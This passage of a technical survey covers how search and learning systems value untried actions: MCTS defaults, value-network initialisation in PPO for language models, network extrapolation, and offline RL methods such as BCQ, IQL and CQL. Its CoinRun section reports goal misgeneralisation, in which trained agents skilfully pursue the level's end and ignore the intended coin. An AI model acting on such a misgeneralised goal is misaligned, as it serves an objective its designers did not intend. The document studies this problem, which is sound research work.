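| Draw | 0 | 0.30 | any |
| Best tried move | −0.40 | −0.10 | 0.8% |
| MiniZero's board-game formula, scale −1 to +1 | −0.44 | −0.14 | 1.1% |
| Average weighted by visits | −0.47 | −0.17 | 1.3% |
| Plain average | −0.55 | −0.25 | 1.8% |
| MiniZero's formula, scale 0 to 1 (converted) | −0.64 | −0.34 | 2.4% |
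| Loss | −1 | −0.70 | 4.8% |

In *Batch Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Cazenave (2021) compared default values for untried moves in Go. Each version played 400 games per setting against one that used the average value of the tried moves, with the same network and number of simulations. The version with a constant default won 13% of games at 32 simulations per move and 1.75% at 256. The version that used the value of the best tried move won 38% at 32 simulations and 27% at 512. Both fell further behind as the number of simulations increased. Cazenave explains that a constant in the middle of the range makes the search shallow when the average is below it and causes too little exploration when the average is above it. This is strong evidence against a constant default in Go with that network, but the experiment did not test corrections like Leela's or MiniZero's.

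The default can also influence what the network learns. AlphaZero trains its priors to match each move's share of the visits. A move the search never visits therefore has a target of zero, which lowers its prior and shrinks its bonus in later searches. A newer variant, Gumbel AlphaZero, derives its training targets from the moves' values, using the value network's estimate for moves the search did not visit.

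### Value networks for unfinished answers

In game search, a programmer can replace a bad default starting value by changing one line of code. When developers train a language model, the starting values may come from another network, and nobody has chosen them individually.

*Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO) is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. In language-model training, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action is the next token. The reward usually comes only with the special token that ends the answer, so PPO trains a second network, the *value network*, to predict the final reward from any unfinished answer. If a token raises this prediction, training makes that token more likely.

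Developers often start the value network as a copy of the reward model, since both turn text into a single number. But the reward model learned to score only finished answers, so its outputs for unfinished text are extrapolations. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) list these outputs for one summary in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. The outputs start at −4.87 on the first token, fall as low as −7.04, and reach 0.65 on the end token. Across all their models, outputs before the end token were almost always negative.

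An answer that never reaches the end token has no valid score, so Huang and colleagues give it a fixed −1. They also shift the scores so that human-written summaries average 0, which makes −1 a penalty compared with a typical human summary. But a finished summary can still score lower than an unfinished one, as one of theirs did at −3.4.

### Why the copied values shorten answers

PPO judges each token by its *advantage*, an estimate of how much better things went than the value network predicted. With V for the value network's output and no discounting, the surprise at token t is

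δ_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

and the advantage adds up later surprises with shrinking weights:

A_t = δ_t + λ δ_{t+1} + λ² δ_{t+2} + …

The constant λ is usually 0.95. A lower λ makes the estimate less noisy but more dependent on V, because it gives little weight to rewards far in the future.

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, found that PPO made a language model worse at competition mathematics. The model's answers, which included a long *chain of thought* (the reasoning it writes before its final answer), became much shorter as soon as training began. An automatic checker gave 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one, ignoring the reasoning, so the reward itself was unlikely to favour short answers. However, the advantages were higher for earlier tokens.

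Yuan and colleagues trace this to the copied value network. It gives less complete answers lower scores, so V tends to rise as the answer grows, and nearly every token produces a positive surprise. Suppose V starts at −5 and rises evenly to 1 over 500 tokens, and the answer is correct. Each surprise, δ, is then 0.012. The first token's advantage is a sum over many of these surprises and comes to 0.24. The advantage is 0.10 for a token with ten steps left and 0.012 for the last token. If the model was certain to answer correctly all along, the true advantage of each token is zero. Many implementations also subtract the batch's average advantage, which makes the small positive advantages of late tokens negative. Training then makes text late in long answers less likely.

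With the same numbers, stopping early can look attractive. If the model ends its answer at the start and gets it wrong, the reward is −1. The value network predicted −5, so the end token has an advantage of −1 − (−5) = 4. Continuing for 500 tokens to a correct answer has an advantage of only 0.24, because the next unfinished text gets nearly the same low value and the final reward is too distant to count. With λ = 1, the surprises add up to the final reward minus V at the start, which is 6 for the correct answer and 4 for the wrong one. The error in V then raises both by the same amount and no longer favours stopping.

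### Slow correction and its repair

PPO keeps training the value network, but λ = 0.95 also makes its errors slower to correct. The usual training target for V is the old estimate plus the advantage. If V is −5 throughout and the reward is 1, the final surprise of 6 is weighted by 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, in the advantage of a token 100 steps earlier. The target for that token is therefore −4.96, when the correct value is 1. Bootstrapping causes the same slow correction after a very optimistic start, except that here the initial values are too low.

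Yuan and colleagues propose VC-PPO, a repaired version of PPO. Before the main training, they let the fixed language model write answers and train the value network to predict the rewards for these answers. In this *value pretraining*, λ is 1, so the target is the actual reward and contains no estimates. The network's error falls quickly at first, which they interpret as getting the general range right, and then more slowly as it learns which tokens help. With pretraining, answer length no longer collapsed.

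The main training then uses λ = 1 for the value network's targets and λ = 0.95 for the advantages, because less noisy advantages speed up learning and large language models are expensive to train. Yuan and colleagues argue that using separate settings adds no bias to the policy updates. That holds for the estimate V(s_t) that the formula subtracts, but advantages with λ below 1 also contain estimates for later states, so the value network still has to be accurate.

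*VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) combined both repairs with five other changes. One sets λ for the advantages to 1 − 1/(0.05 · l), where l is the length of the answer in tokens. A fixed λ of 0.95 makes an advantage depend mainly on the next 20 tokens or so. The new formula makes it depend mainly on roughly the next 5% of the answer, or 50 tokens in a 1,000-token answer.

The two teams share some members and work at ByteDance. Both trained 32-billion-parameter Qwen models and tested them on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

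| Training method | Yuan and colleagues | *VAPO* |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5.6 | 5 |
| Full method without value pretraining | – | 11 |
| Full method without separate λ settings | 29.4 | 33 |
| Full method without length-dependent λ | – | 45 |
| Full method | 41.9 | 60 |
| Best comparison method without a value network | 35.8 | 50 |

Yuan and colleagues describe both repairs as essential, but their table has no run with separate λ settings and no pretraining. *VAPO* reports one. Removing value pretraining lowered the score by 49 points, more than removing any of the other six changes, and the model's answers collapsed as they did under ordinary PPO. The two columns come from different set-ups, so the gap between 41.9 and 60 does not measure the effect of the extra changes.

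Accuracy also depended on the amount of value pretraining. In a separate comparison by Yuan and colleagues, it was 20.6% after 50 steps, 30.1% after 100 and 25.1% after 150. They suggest that the longest run overfitted. Three repeated runs of the complete VAPO method all peaked at 60 or 61, so the large differences in the VAPO results are hard to attribute to chance. However, those results come from one company, one family of models and one type of task.

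Huang and colleagues recommend initializing the value network as a copy of the reward model, because this can greatly improve the first policy updates. They trained models to write summaries of at most 53 tokens. At that length, the final reward still has a weight of about 7% at the first token, while over 1,000 tokens it has practically none. Their reward also came from the reward model, so the copied network already had the right values for finished summaries. In the mathematics experiments, a checker supplied the reward, so a copied network could be wrong even about finished answers.

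### Comparing finished answers instead

Methods such as GRPO and DAPO, the comparison methods in the table, avoid the problem by having no value network. They sample several answers to each prompt and use the group's average reward in place of the prediction. If four of 16 answers are correct, with rewards of 1 and −1, the average is −0.5. Each correct answer is then 1.5 above the average and each wrong one 0.5 below it. GRPO also divides these differences by the group's standard deviation. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so unfinished text doesn't need a value.

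Scoring each answer only against the others in its group makes the feedback less precise. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so a useless detour in a correct answer is rewarded as much as the steps that were needed, and a sound step in a wrong answer is penalized as much as the mistake. If all the answers in a group receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. *VAPO* argues that a well-trained value network can give finer feedback, and its ten-point lead over DAPO supports this. However, VAPO also includes extra training on correct answers, which was worth about six points, so the lead can't be credited to the value network alone.

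## What neural networks predict for unfamiliar inputs

Extrapolated values, such as the scores of around −5 for unfinished answers, follow patterns. A network's output often continues in a straight line as inputs become extreme, but often moves towards an average when an image or a text is merely strange.

The training data alone do not determine the correct output for an unfamiliar input. As *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) points out, infinitely many processes agree on any limited range of inputs but differ by any amount outside it. One of its examples is the sine wave between −π and π. A ninth-degree polynomial stays within 0.01 of the sine there, but at 2π the polynomial is about 11.9 and the sine is 0. A network could fit data from that range almost perfectly and then follow either curve or neither outside it, depending on its architecture and training.

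### Straight lines beyond the data

The best-understood case is the ReLU network. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The network's output is therefore made of finitely many straight pieces, so along any ray from the origin it eventually follows a single straight line.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that a network's output becomes nearly linear almost as soon as a ray from the origin leaves the training data. When they fitted straight lines to the outputs of trained networks beyond that point, the lines always accounted for more than 99% of the variation. They also proved that, for infinitely wide networks with two layers, the slope of the output approaches a fixed value as the distance t from the origin grows, and the difference between the slope and that value shrinks roughly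 in proportion to 1/t.

Suppose a robot has tried motor forces up to 0.5, and its estimated value rises from 8 at a force of 0.4 to 10 at a force of 0.5. If the line continues, the estimate is 20 for a force of 1 and 100 for a force of 5, whatever those forces would really do. If the estimates had been falling near the edge of the data, the untried forces would get low values instead. The same network can therefore have high default values in one direction and low ones in another. A greedy system will choose forces in the direction where the estimates rise, and *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* (2023) links this growth in the estimates to inflated values for extreme actions in offline learning.

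A straight continuation is correct if the true function is straight. Xu and colleagues proved that a wide two-layer network recovers a linear function everywhere if it has enough training data surrounding the origin in every direction. In their experiments, networks extrapolated linear functions well and failed on quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. The errors on linear functions became much larger when one input was constant throughout the training data or when some inputs were always negative. Xu and colleagues connect this to misleading correlations in real data. If camels appear only in deserts, the data lack some combinations of features, and the guarantee no longer applies.

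Predictions also depend on the direction of extrapolation. In *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel*, Kim (2025) considers a wide ReLU network whose training data all lie very far from the origin on one side. Near the origin, the network's output follows a quadratic curve.

### Other activation functions

A unit's *activation function* is the formula it applies to its weighted sum, and ReLU is a common one. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained small networks with three different activation functions to compute x² for inputs between −3 and 3. Beyond that range, the ReLU network continued at roughly the slope it had at the edge, about 6. This gives about 27 at x = 6, where the correct answer is 36, and the gap widens further out.

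The sigmoid function maps every sum to a value between 0 and 1, so each unit's output eventually stops changing. The sigmoid network's predictions levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, although no training answer was above 9.

GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU that many language models use. A single GELU unit grows on one side and flattens out on the other, but a network of them can grow on both sides. The network of Rocha and colleagues had 34 units that grow to the right and 30 that grow to the left, which together made its output grow without limit in both directions. At x = 200 and x = −200 it gave about 1,100 and 1,180, while the correct answer at both points is 40,000. In a wider test, the outputs of 14 of 15 networks of various sizes grew on both sides.

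*Why Cannot Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (2025) proves that the outputs of networks with sigmoid or tanh units approach constants exponentially fast outside a bounded region. This limits the size of the errors but does not make the predictions right. In an example from *A Critical Assessment of PINNs and Operator Learning for Geotechnical Engineering* (2025), networks learned from two years of data how far the ground sinks under a load, then predicted the next eight years. Their typical error was 2 to 3 mm during the first two years. Over the longer period, it was 104 mm with ReLU, where the predicted sinking continued, and 32 mm with tanh or sigmoid, where it stopped too early.

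### Drift towards a constant

These experiments used a handful of inputs at most, whereas an image contains thousands of numbers. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a different pattern for such inputs. As images or texts became less like the training data, the networks' predictions moved towards a constant, and it was usually close to the best guess anyone could make without looking at the input. They define this guess as the single output f that minimises the average training loss:

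f* = argmin_f (1/N) Σᵢ L(f, yᵢ)

Here the yᵢ are the N training labels and L is the loss, which measures how far a prediction is from a label. With squared error, f* is the average label. If a network learns to predict returns from three equally common kinds of screen, with returns of 2, 4 and 9, then f* is 5. The network's default value for an unfamiliar screen would be near 5, which is higher than two of the familiar returns and lower than the third. With the usual loss for classification, f* is the share of each class in the training data.

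Kang and colleagues tested this on eight datasets, including everyday photographs, skin lesions, faces and Amazon reviews. The unfamiliar inputs included sketches of objects the network had been trained to recognize in photographs, blurred faces, and reviews by customers who weren't in the training data. They measured unfamiliarity by training a simple classifier to tell the new inputs from the training data and recording how well it did. The better it did, the closer the network's predictions came to f*. This held for several loss functions and for both convolutional networks and transformers.

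Each layer of a neural network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a constant bias. During training, the weights come to match the patterns that familiar inputs produce. An unfamiliar input produces patterns that match the weights less well, so the product is smaller, and it shrinks further from layer to layer. By the last layers, little remains except the biases. When Kang and colleagues set the input to a late layer to zero, so that only the biases after that point could affect the result, the output was close to f*.

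One reported exception is *adversarial inputs*, which somebody has altered on purpose to make a network fail. On altered images of handwritten digits, the signal was larger at every layer than on ordinary ones, and the predictions moved away from f*. The alterations probably push an image towards patterns that the weights match strongly. Predictions therefore tend to drift towards a constant on inputs that happen to be unfamiliar, but this offers little protection when somebody searches for inputs that produce extreme outputs.

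The other exception arose without an adversary, in a network that estimated people's ages from their faces. Its estimates drifted towards f* when the images were blurred, but rose and moved away from f* when Kang and colleagues added specks of noise. They suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven skin texture as a sign of wrinkles. Unfamiliar input can thus strengthen a feature that the network relies on, and nobody has yet found a way to predict which kinds of input will do this.

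### Extreme inputs and strange ones

The two patterns are compatible because the experiments changed different things. Xu and colleagues moved inputs further from the origin, which made the input values larger. Kang and colleagues mostly changed what an image showed while keeping its pixel values in the normal range, and their proof assumes inputs of limited size. The same ReLU network could show both patterns. Its output may drift towards the average if we rotate an image, and will generally grow in proportion if we multiply every pixel by a million.

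Rocha and colleagues limit their claim about unlimited growth to networks that output an unrestricted number and do not normalise their signals. A classifier's probabilities can't exceed 1, but the raw scores used to compute them can still grow. Rocha and colleagues cite earlier work in which ReLU classifiers assigned probabilities close to 1 to their answers far from the data.

The form of the input is therefore a rough guide to how a network will value unfamiliar states and actions. When the input is a short list of joint angles and motor forces, an untried action often has larger numbers than any in the data, and the network is more likely to extrapolate in a straight line. An unfamiliar game screen, given as an image, is more likely to get a value near the average. This does not carry over directly to Q-learning, where bootstrapping changes the targets during training. Kang and colleagues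 leave that case to future work.

Predicting an average value may also do more harm than predicting an absurd one. Rocha and colleagues argue that a plausible mid-range value arouses less suspicion than one that visibly diverges.

### Rewards that lead to abstention

If the default value is the average reward, a designer can choose the rewards so that predicting the average leads to cautious behaviour. Kang and colleagues show this with a task in which a system sees an image from one of ten equally common classes and can name a class or abstain. The right class earns +1, a wrong one −4 and abstaining 0. The network learns to predict the reward for each of the 11 actions, and the system takes the one with the highest predicted reward.

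Naming any particular class is right for a tenth of the images, so its average reward is

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5

Abstaining always earns 0. For a clear photograph of a car, the predicted reward for answering "car" is near 1, so the system gives that answer. As the image becomes less recognisable, the prediction moves from 1 towards −3.5. If it moves in a straight line, it falls below 0 after 22% of the way. The system abstains whenever the prediction is below 0, so the designer doesn't have to specify what an unfamiliar image looks like.

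A different penalty changes the outcome. Kang and colleagues tested only the penalty in the first row below, and the other rows apply the same arithmetic to other penalties.

| Reward for a wrong class | Average reward for naming a class | Best action at the average | Confidence that makes naming worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −3.5 | abstain | above 80% |
| −1 | −0.8 | abstain | above 50% |
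| −0.1 | +0.01 | name a class | above 9% |
| 0 | +0.1 | name a class | any |

With a penalty of −0.1, the system would name a class even for pure noise, because one guess in ten is right and the penalty for the other nine is small. The reward scale chosen for familiar images also determines what the system does with unfamiliar ones.

In experiments on four image datasets, the system that predicted rewards abstained more often as the images became less familiar. An ordinary classifier almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the right answer in its training data. The two earned similar rewards on familiar images, but the reward predictor's advantage grew as the images became less familiar. Its rewards came fairly close to those of a comparison system whose designers had adjusted its confidence using the unfamiliar images themselves. Kang and colleagues say that specialised methods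 would probably do better.

The average reward also depends on which actions are in the data. The −3.5 average assumes that the network learns the reward for every class on every image, or for classes chosen at random. Suppose instead that it learns from the log of an expert who named a class only when fairly sure and was right 90% of the time. The average reward for naming a class is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−4) = 0.5, which is better than abstaining. A system trained on this log would tend to name a class when the image is unfamiliar, even though the rewards are the same.

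### How layer normalisation bounds a value

The drift towards an average is only a tendency, but *layer normalisation*, a common component, puts a firm limit on how far a value can grow. It subtracts the mean of a layer's outputs from each output and divides the result by their standard deviation. If a distant input makes every output in the layer a thousand times larger, the division cancels the increase.

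Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, used this to bound Q-values for actions outside the data. Write ψ(s, a) for the normalised outputs of the last hidden layer and w for the weights that turn them into a value. Then

|Q(s, a)| = |wᵀ relu(ψ(s, a))| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖ψ(s, a)‖ ≤ ‖w‖ · √n

where n is the number of units and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The first inequality holds because a product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths, and because ReLU can only shorten a vector. The second holds because n numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 form a vector of length √n. Ball and colleagues leave out this last factor and give the bound as ‖w‖. The difference is considerable, since √n is 16 for a layer of 256 units. If ‖w‖ is 2, no state or action can have a value above 32 or below −32, however extreme it is.

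The limit applies to one fixed set of weights, and training can make the weights larger. The limit can also be far above any realistic value. If all the values in the data are around 5, a limit of 32 still allows a serious overestimate. Even so, normalisation had a large effect in practice. When Ball and colleagues combined a fixed dataset with new experience, the Q-values in their harder tasks sometimes grew out of control without normalisation. Adding it stopped this and improved performance. They preferred normalisation to methods that penalise unfamiliar actions because it leaves the agent free to try them. *WOMBET* (2026) uses the same limit when an agent moves from an old dataset to a new environment.

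*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) studies infinitely wide networks trained until they fit their data. Without layer normalisation, some datasets lead to outputs that grow without limit. With a single normalised layer anywhere in the network, the output averaged over the random starting weights has a finite bound for every dataset. This result depends on how training finds the weights. The paper also proves that some weights that fit the data equally well give arbitrarily large outputs even with normalisation.

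Ziomek and colleagues tested networks with and without layer normalisation on a prediction task about protein structure. The networks learned from proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms and were then tested on larger ones. Networks with layer normalisation explained about 50% of the variation among the larger proteins, compared with 31% for the network without it, although they had done about equally well on small ones. A network whose output levels off will still be wrong if the true quantity keeps rising, and Ziomek and colleagues do not claim to have solved extrapolation.

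### CoinRun

A value can also be wrong when nothing in the input is extreme or strange. In the video game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. When they tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent remains competent in a new situation but acts as if a different reward applied.

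The training rewards were correct, but no training level had a coin halfway along or an end wall without a coin, so both situations were unrated. The agents were trained with PPO, so each had a value network as well as a policy. Langosco and colleagues gave the value network 950 images from different stages of the levels, some with a coin in view and some without. Its output was much higher at the end of a level than anywhere else, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage, so an end wall without a coin got a high value even though it is worth nothing.

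In another test, the agent could walk through the end wall. The value network's output was typically highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall, so an agent that followed these values would have stopped there. Instead, the agent walked through the wall all 114 times it reached it. The policy had learned to go right, while the value network had learned to assign high value to being next to the wall. In PPO, the value network guides training but does not choose the actions afterwards, so the policy could have failed even if every value had been correct.

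Agents missed the coin far less often when it lay in a random place in just 2% of the training levels. But in a related maze experiment, an agent trained to find cheese near the upper right corner kept heading for that corner until the area where the cheese could appear was quite large.

*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why variety in training environments matters. If the environments never vary a misleading feature in distinguishable ways, even unlimited data may not be enough to identify the right feature. A few varied environments can therefore be more useful than many similar ones. The agent could not have learned whether the coin or the wall mattered from a hundred thousand more levels with the coin on the right.

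The network's own uncertainty may not reveal the problem either. In a simple classification task in *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026), a model that has learned a misleading feature is confidently wrong on the cases where that feature and the right one disagree. If its developers ask people to label only the cases it is unsure about, they will miss these cases, which most need labels.

### Choosing among several reward functions

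Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the company Aligned AI, and his colleagues propose making the ambiguity explicit. They argue that most human concepts stand for a collection of features that usually occur together, and that a concept stops working when a change in the world separates those features. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) calls this *model splintering*. One of its examples is death, which people once defined as the heart stopping. That definition worked until surgeons began to stop hearts during transplants, and an AI police officer that still used it would arrest the surgeons. *Concept extrapolation* means extending a concept to the new situation while keeping as much of its meaning as possible.

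One proposal for learned rewards is to generate several reward functions that all fit the training data, find situations where they disagree, and then choose among them. In CoinRun, for example, one function could reward reaching the coin and another could reward reaching the right-hand end of the level. Both fit every training level because the coin is always at the right-hand end, but they disagree when the coin is elsewhere.

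In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested this with an algorithm called ACE. Their agent first learned from levels with the coin on the right. It then moved mainly to the right through 50 levels with the coin in random places, receiving no rewards, and saved the images from the first 50 time steps. ACE compared these images with the training data and produced two reward functions, which turned out to correspond to the coin and to the right-hand end of the level. It could then show a person one high-scoring image for each function, and the person would pick the one showing the intended goal. The agent then trained for 100,000 time steps on the new kind of level, using the chosen function in place of real rewards.

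A second version asked nobody and maximised the average of the two functions. Armstrong and colleagues tested the agents on 50,000 new levels:

| Agent | Levels in which it reached the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right, sometimes jumping | 55.5% |
| Ordinary training | 59.1% |
| ACE, average of both reward functions | 65.4% |
| ACE, one human choice | 71.7% |

An agent that keeps moving right often runs into the coin by accident, so the first row is the baseline. The ordinary agent was only 3.6 points better, perhaps because it had learned to avoid monsters and pits. With one human choice, ACE was 16.2 points better. It also turned back for a coin behind it in a level where the ordinary agent kept jumping against the end wall.

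So a single answer from a person changed the value of every unrated position in the game. The average of the reward functions did fairly well without an answer, but an agent in CoinRun can usually collect the coin and still go right. When two reward functions give high values to incompatible actions, the action with the highest average value may be poor according to whichever function is correct.

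The comparison also favours ACE because it saw images from the new levels and trained on them, while the ordinary agent did neither. Part of the improvement may therefore come from practice. The ACE agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. Armstrong and colleagues tested one game with two plausible goals and report no repeated training runs, yet they describe the challenge as solved. The results are hard to check because the algorithm is proprietary and its developers produced all of them. Most real tasks have more than two candidate goals, and a person can choose the right reward function only if the algorithm has generated it.

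## Pessimistic values for untried actions in fixed data

In offline reinforcement learning, bootstrapping uses a network's value estimates for untried actions to calculate the values of recorded ones. Fujimoto and colleagues use the term *extrapolation error* for the unrealistic values given to state-action pairs missing from the data. Pessimistic methods either leave untried actions out of the calculation or lower their estimates.

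### How the maximum inflates the guesses

Suppose a log contains a robot's movement a in state s, the reward r and the next state s′. The Q-learning target for that movement is r + γ max Q(s′, a′). The log may contain only one or two of the movements available in s′, so the network extrapolates values for the others. Some of these estimates are too high and some are too low, and the maximum usually selects one that is too high. The error then enters the target for the logged movement a, and later updates spread it to the movements that came before a.

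For example, suppose every state has ten actions and every reward is 0, so the true value of every action is 0. Each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average of the ten estimates is correct, but the highest of them is 1.54 on average. With γ = 0.9, the target for an action that leads to such a state is therefore about 1.4 instead of 0. In the next round, the estimates centre on 1.4, the maximum adds another 1.54, and the target becomes 0.9 × (1.4 + 1.54), or about 2.6. The bias b stops growing when

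b = 0.9 × (b + 1.54)

which gives b ≈ 13.9. Errors that are zero on average have produced estimates almost 14 points too high. With γ = 0.99, the bias would be about 152.

The bias also grows with the number of untried actions. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, the expected largest error is 0.56 standard deviations for two actions and 2.51 for a hundred. Real errors are rarely independent, because a network gives similar actions similar values, and this reduces the bias. But real errors may not average zero, and an estimate that rises in a straight line beyond the data can be wrong by far more than one standard deviation.

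Fujimoto and colleagues observed the process in a simulated hopping robot. They gave a learner a million recorded steps from an expert, so it only had to copy them. It soon began to choose movements the expert had not made, its value estimates grew without limit, and it failed to learn the task. With more varied data, in which the recorded movements included a lot of random noise, the estimates were still highly unstable and the robot performed poorly.

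### Actions tried only a few times

Actions that appear only a few times in the data can also cause this problem. In *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) analyse a choice among actions with noisy rewards, where the estimate for each action is its average recorded reward. If a single reward has a standard deviation of 1, the average of n rewards has a standard deviation of 1/√n. The least-tried actions therefore tend to have the largest errors and are most likely to have the highest estimate by luck.

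Suppose all ten actions are worth 0, nine of them have 100 recorded tries each, and the tenth has one. The tenth has the highest average in about 44% of such datasets, and when it does, its estimate is about 0.9 too high. Even if it were worth half a point less than the others, it would still have the highest average about a quarter of the time.

Jin, Yang and Wang call this a *spurious correlation*, because the same data determine both the errors and the choice of action. An action chosen without looking at the data would have an expected error of zero. An algorithm can remove this source of loss, but no algorithm can remove what they call *intrinsic uncertainty*, which comes from not having enough data on the best actions.

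### BCQ

The most direct remedy is to take the maximum only over actions in the data. For tables, Fujimoto and colleagues change one term in the Q-learning update:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ], with the maximum over a′ such that (s′, a′) is in the data

The resulting policy can still be better than the one that collected the data, because it can join parts of different episodes. Suppose one recorded trip goes from the front door through a junction to a dead end, and another goes from a side door through the same junction to the exit. The method learns to go from the front door to the exit, although no recorded trip does.

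Fujimoto and colleagues prove that, when actions have no random effects, this method finds the best policy that uses only recorded state-action pairs. From any recorded state, this policy does at least as well as the one that collected the data. The proof requires every recorded next state to have at least one recorded action, unless the episode ends there. Logs of complete episodes meet this condition.

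The restriction to environments without randomness matters because a single record there shows everything there is to know about an action. If rewards are random, the method treats a value based on one lucky record as just as reliable as a value based on a thousand records, so it does not solve the problem of actions tried only a few times.

A robot rarely makes the same movement twice, so a network version needs to recognise similar ones. *Batch-constrained deep Q-learning* (BCQ) trains a generative model, a network that produces new examples resembling its training data, to propose movements that are likely in the current state. A second network can adjust each proposal within a fixed range, and the system takes the movement with the highest Q-value. BCQ imitates the data if it uses one proposal and no adjustment, and becomes ordinary Q-learning if it uses very many proposals and unlimited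 adjustment.

BCQ also trains two Q-networks and averages their estimates, with more weight on the lower one. With weights of 0.75 and 0.25, estimates of 5.8 and 6.2 give 5.9, while estimates of 2 and 10 give 4. Both pairs have a mean of 6, so BCQ lowers the value more when the networks disagree more.

In Fujimoto and colleagues' tests on simulated robots, BCQ was the only method that matched or beat the data-collecting policy in every task. When the data came from an expert whose movements were random 30% of the time and noisy otherwise, BCQ did much better than the expert. Plain imitation did best when the data came from an expert without such noise. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found a similar pattern in Atari games with data from a single policy. The existing algorithms did worse than that policy, and a version of BCQ for games did better than all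 of those algorithms.

### IQL

BCQ still evaluates actions that a generative model produces, and some of them may be unlike anything in the data. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) avoids this with IQL, a method that trains only on the values of recorded actions.

IQL trains a second network, V(s), to estimate how good the better recorded actions in a state are. *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) writes out the training losses. For each recorded pair, the loss for V is

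|κ − 1[Q(s, a) < V(s)]| · (Q(s, a) − V(s))²

where 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If an action's value is above V, its squared error has weight κ. If the value is below V, the weight is 1 − κ. The V that minimises this loss is an *expectile*. With κ = 0.5 it is the ordinary average, and as κ approaches 1 it approaches the highest value among the recorded actions.

Suppose a state has two recorded actions, one worth 0 and the other worth 1. If they are equally common in the data, V equals κ. If the better action makes up only a tenth of the records, V falls to 0.5 for κ = 0.9 and to 0.92 for κ = 0.99. IQL therefore partly discounts an action that is rare in the data, even if its value is known exactly.

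The target for Q(s, a) is r + γV(s′), which contains no untried action. Q is trained with an ordinary squared error, so it averages over good and bad luck in what follows an action. If IQL applied the lopsided loss directly to observed outcomes, it would favour actions that turned out well by luck.

Finally, IQL trains a policy to imitate the recorded actions, weighting each one by exp(β[Q(s, a) − V(s)]). In the example where the better action has a tenth of the records and V is 0.5, β = 3 gives the better action a weight of 4.5 and the worse one 0.22. The policy then chooses the better action 69% of the time, up from 10% in the data.

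A low κ underrates rare good actions, while a high κ again comes close to taking a maximum over noisy estimates, although only over recorded actions. In tests of design choices in *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023), setting κ too high lowered IQL's total score by 16.2%.

### CQL

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, keep the usual update and add a penalty that lowers the values of actions the data support poorly. The most common form of conservative Q-learning (CQL) trains the Q-network to minimise

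α · E_s [ log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − E_{a in data} Q(s, a) ] + ½ · E [ (Q(s, a) − target)² ]

Here E_s is an average over the recorded states, "a in data" means an action drawn from those recorded in state s, and α is the weight of the penalty. The first term, log Σ exp, is a smooth version of the maximum, which for values of 0, 0 and 2 is 2.24. Reducing this term lowers the highest estimates, while the second term raises the values of recorded actions. The last term is the ordinary Q-learning error.

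The penalty pushes each action's value by α times the difference between two shares: the action's share of the records in that state, and exp Q(s, a) divided by the sum of exp Q over all actions. Suppose three actions have equal values and only the first is in the data. The second share is then 1/3 for each action. The first action's share of the records is 1, so the penalty pushes its value up by 2α/3. The other two have no records, so the penalty pushes each of their values down by α/3.

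| Values of the recorded action and the two untried ones | Recorded action | First untried action | Second untried action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | +0.67 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| 0, 0, 2 | +0.89 | −0.11 | −0.79 |
| 0, −3, −3 | +0.09 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The numbers in the last three columns are multiples of α. In the second row, most of the downward pressure falls on the untried action with the highest estimate, the one the maximum would have selected. In the third row, both untried actions are already well below the recorded one, so the pressure has almost disappeared.

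For recorded actions, the squared error limits how far the penalty can move the value. An untried action has no target, so in a table its value would keep falling throughout training, though more and more slowly. In a network, its value also depends on the parameters it shares with recorded actions. The penalty can lower the value of a recorded action too. If three actions have equal values and make up 90%, 10% and 0% of the records, the second action's value goes down by 0.23 times α.

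### What the CQL theorem guarantees

Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a large enough α, CQL does not overestimate the value of the learned policy in any recorded state. This value is an average over the actions the policy might take, so the theorem does not rule out an overestimate for an individual action.

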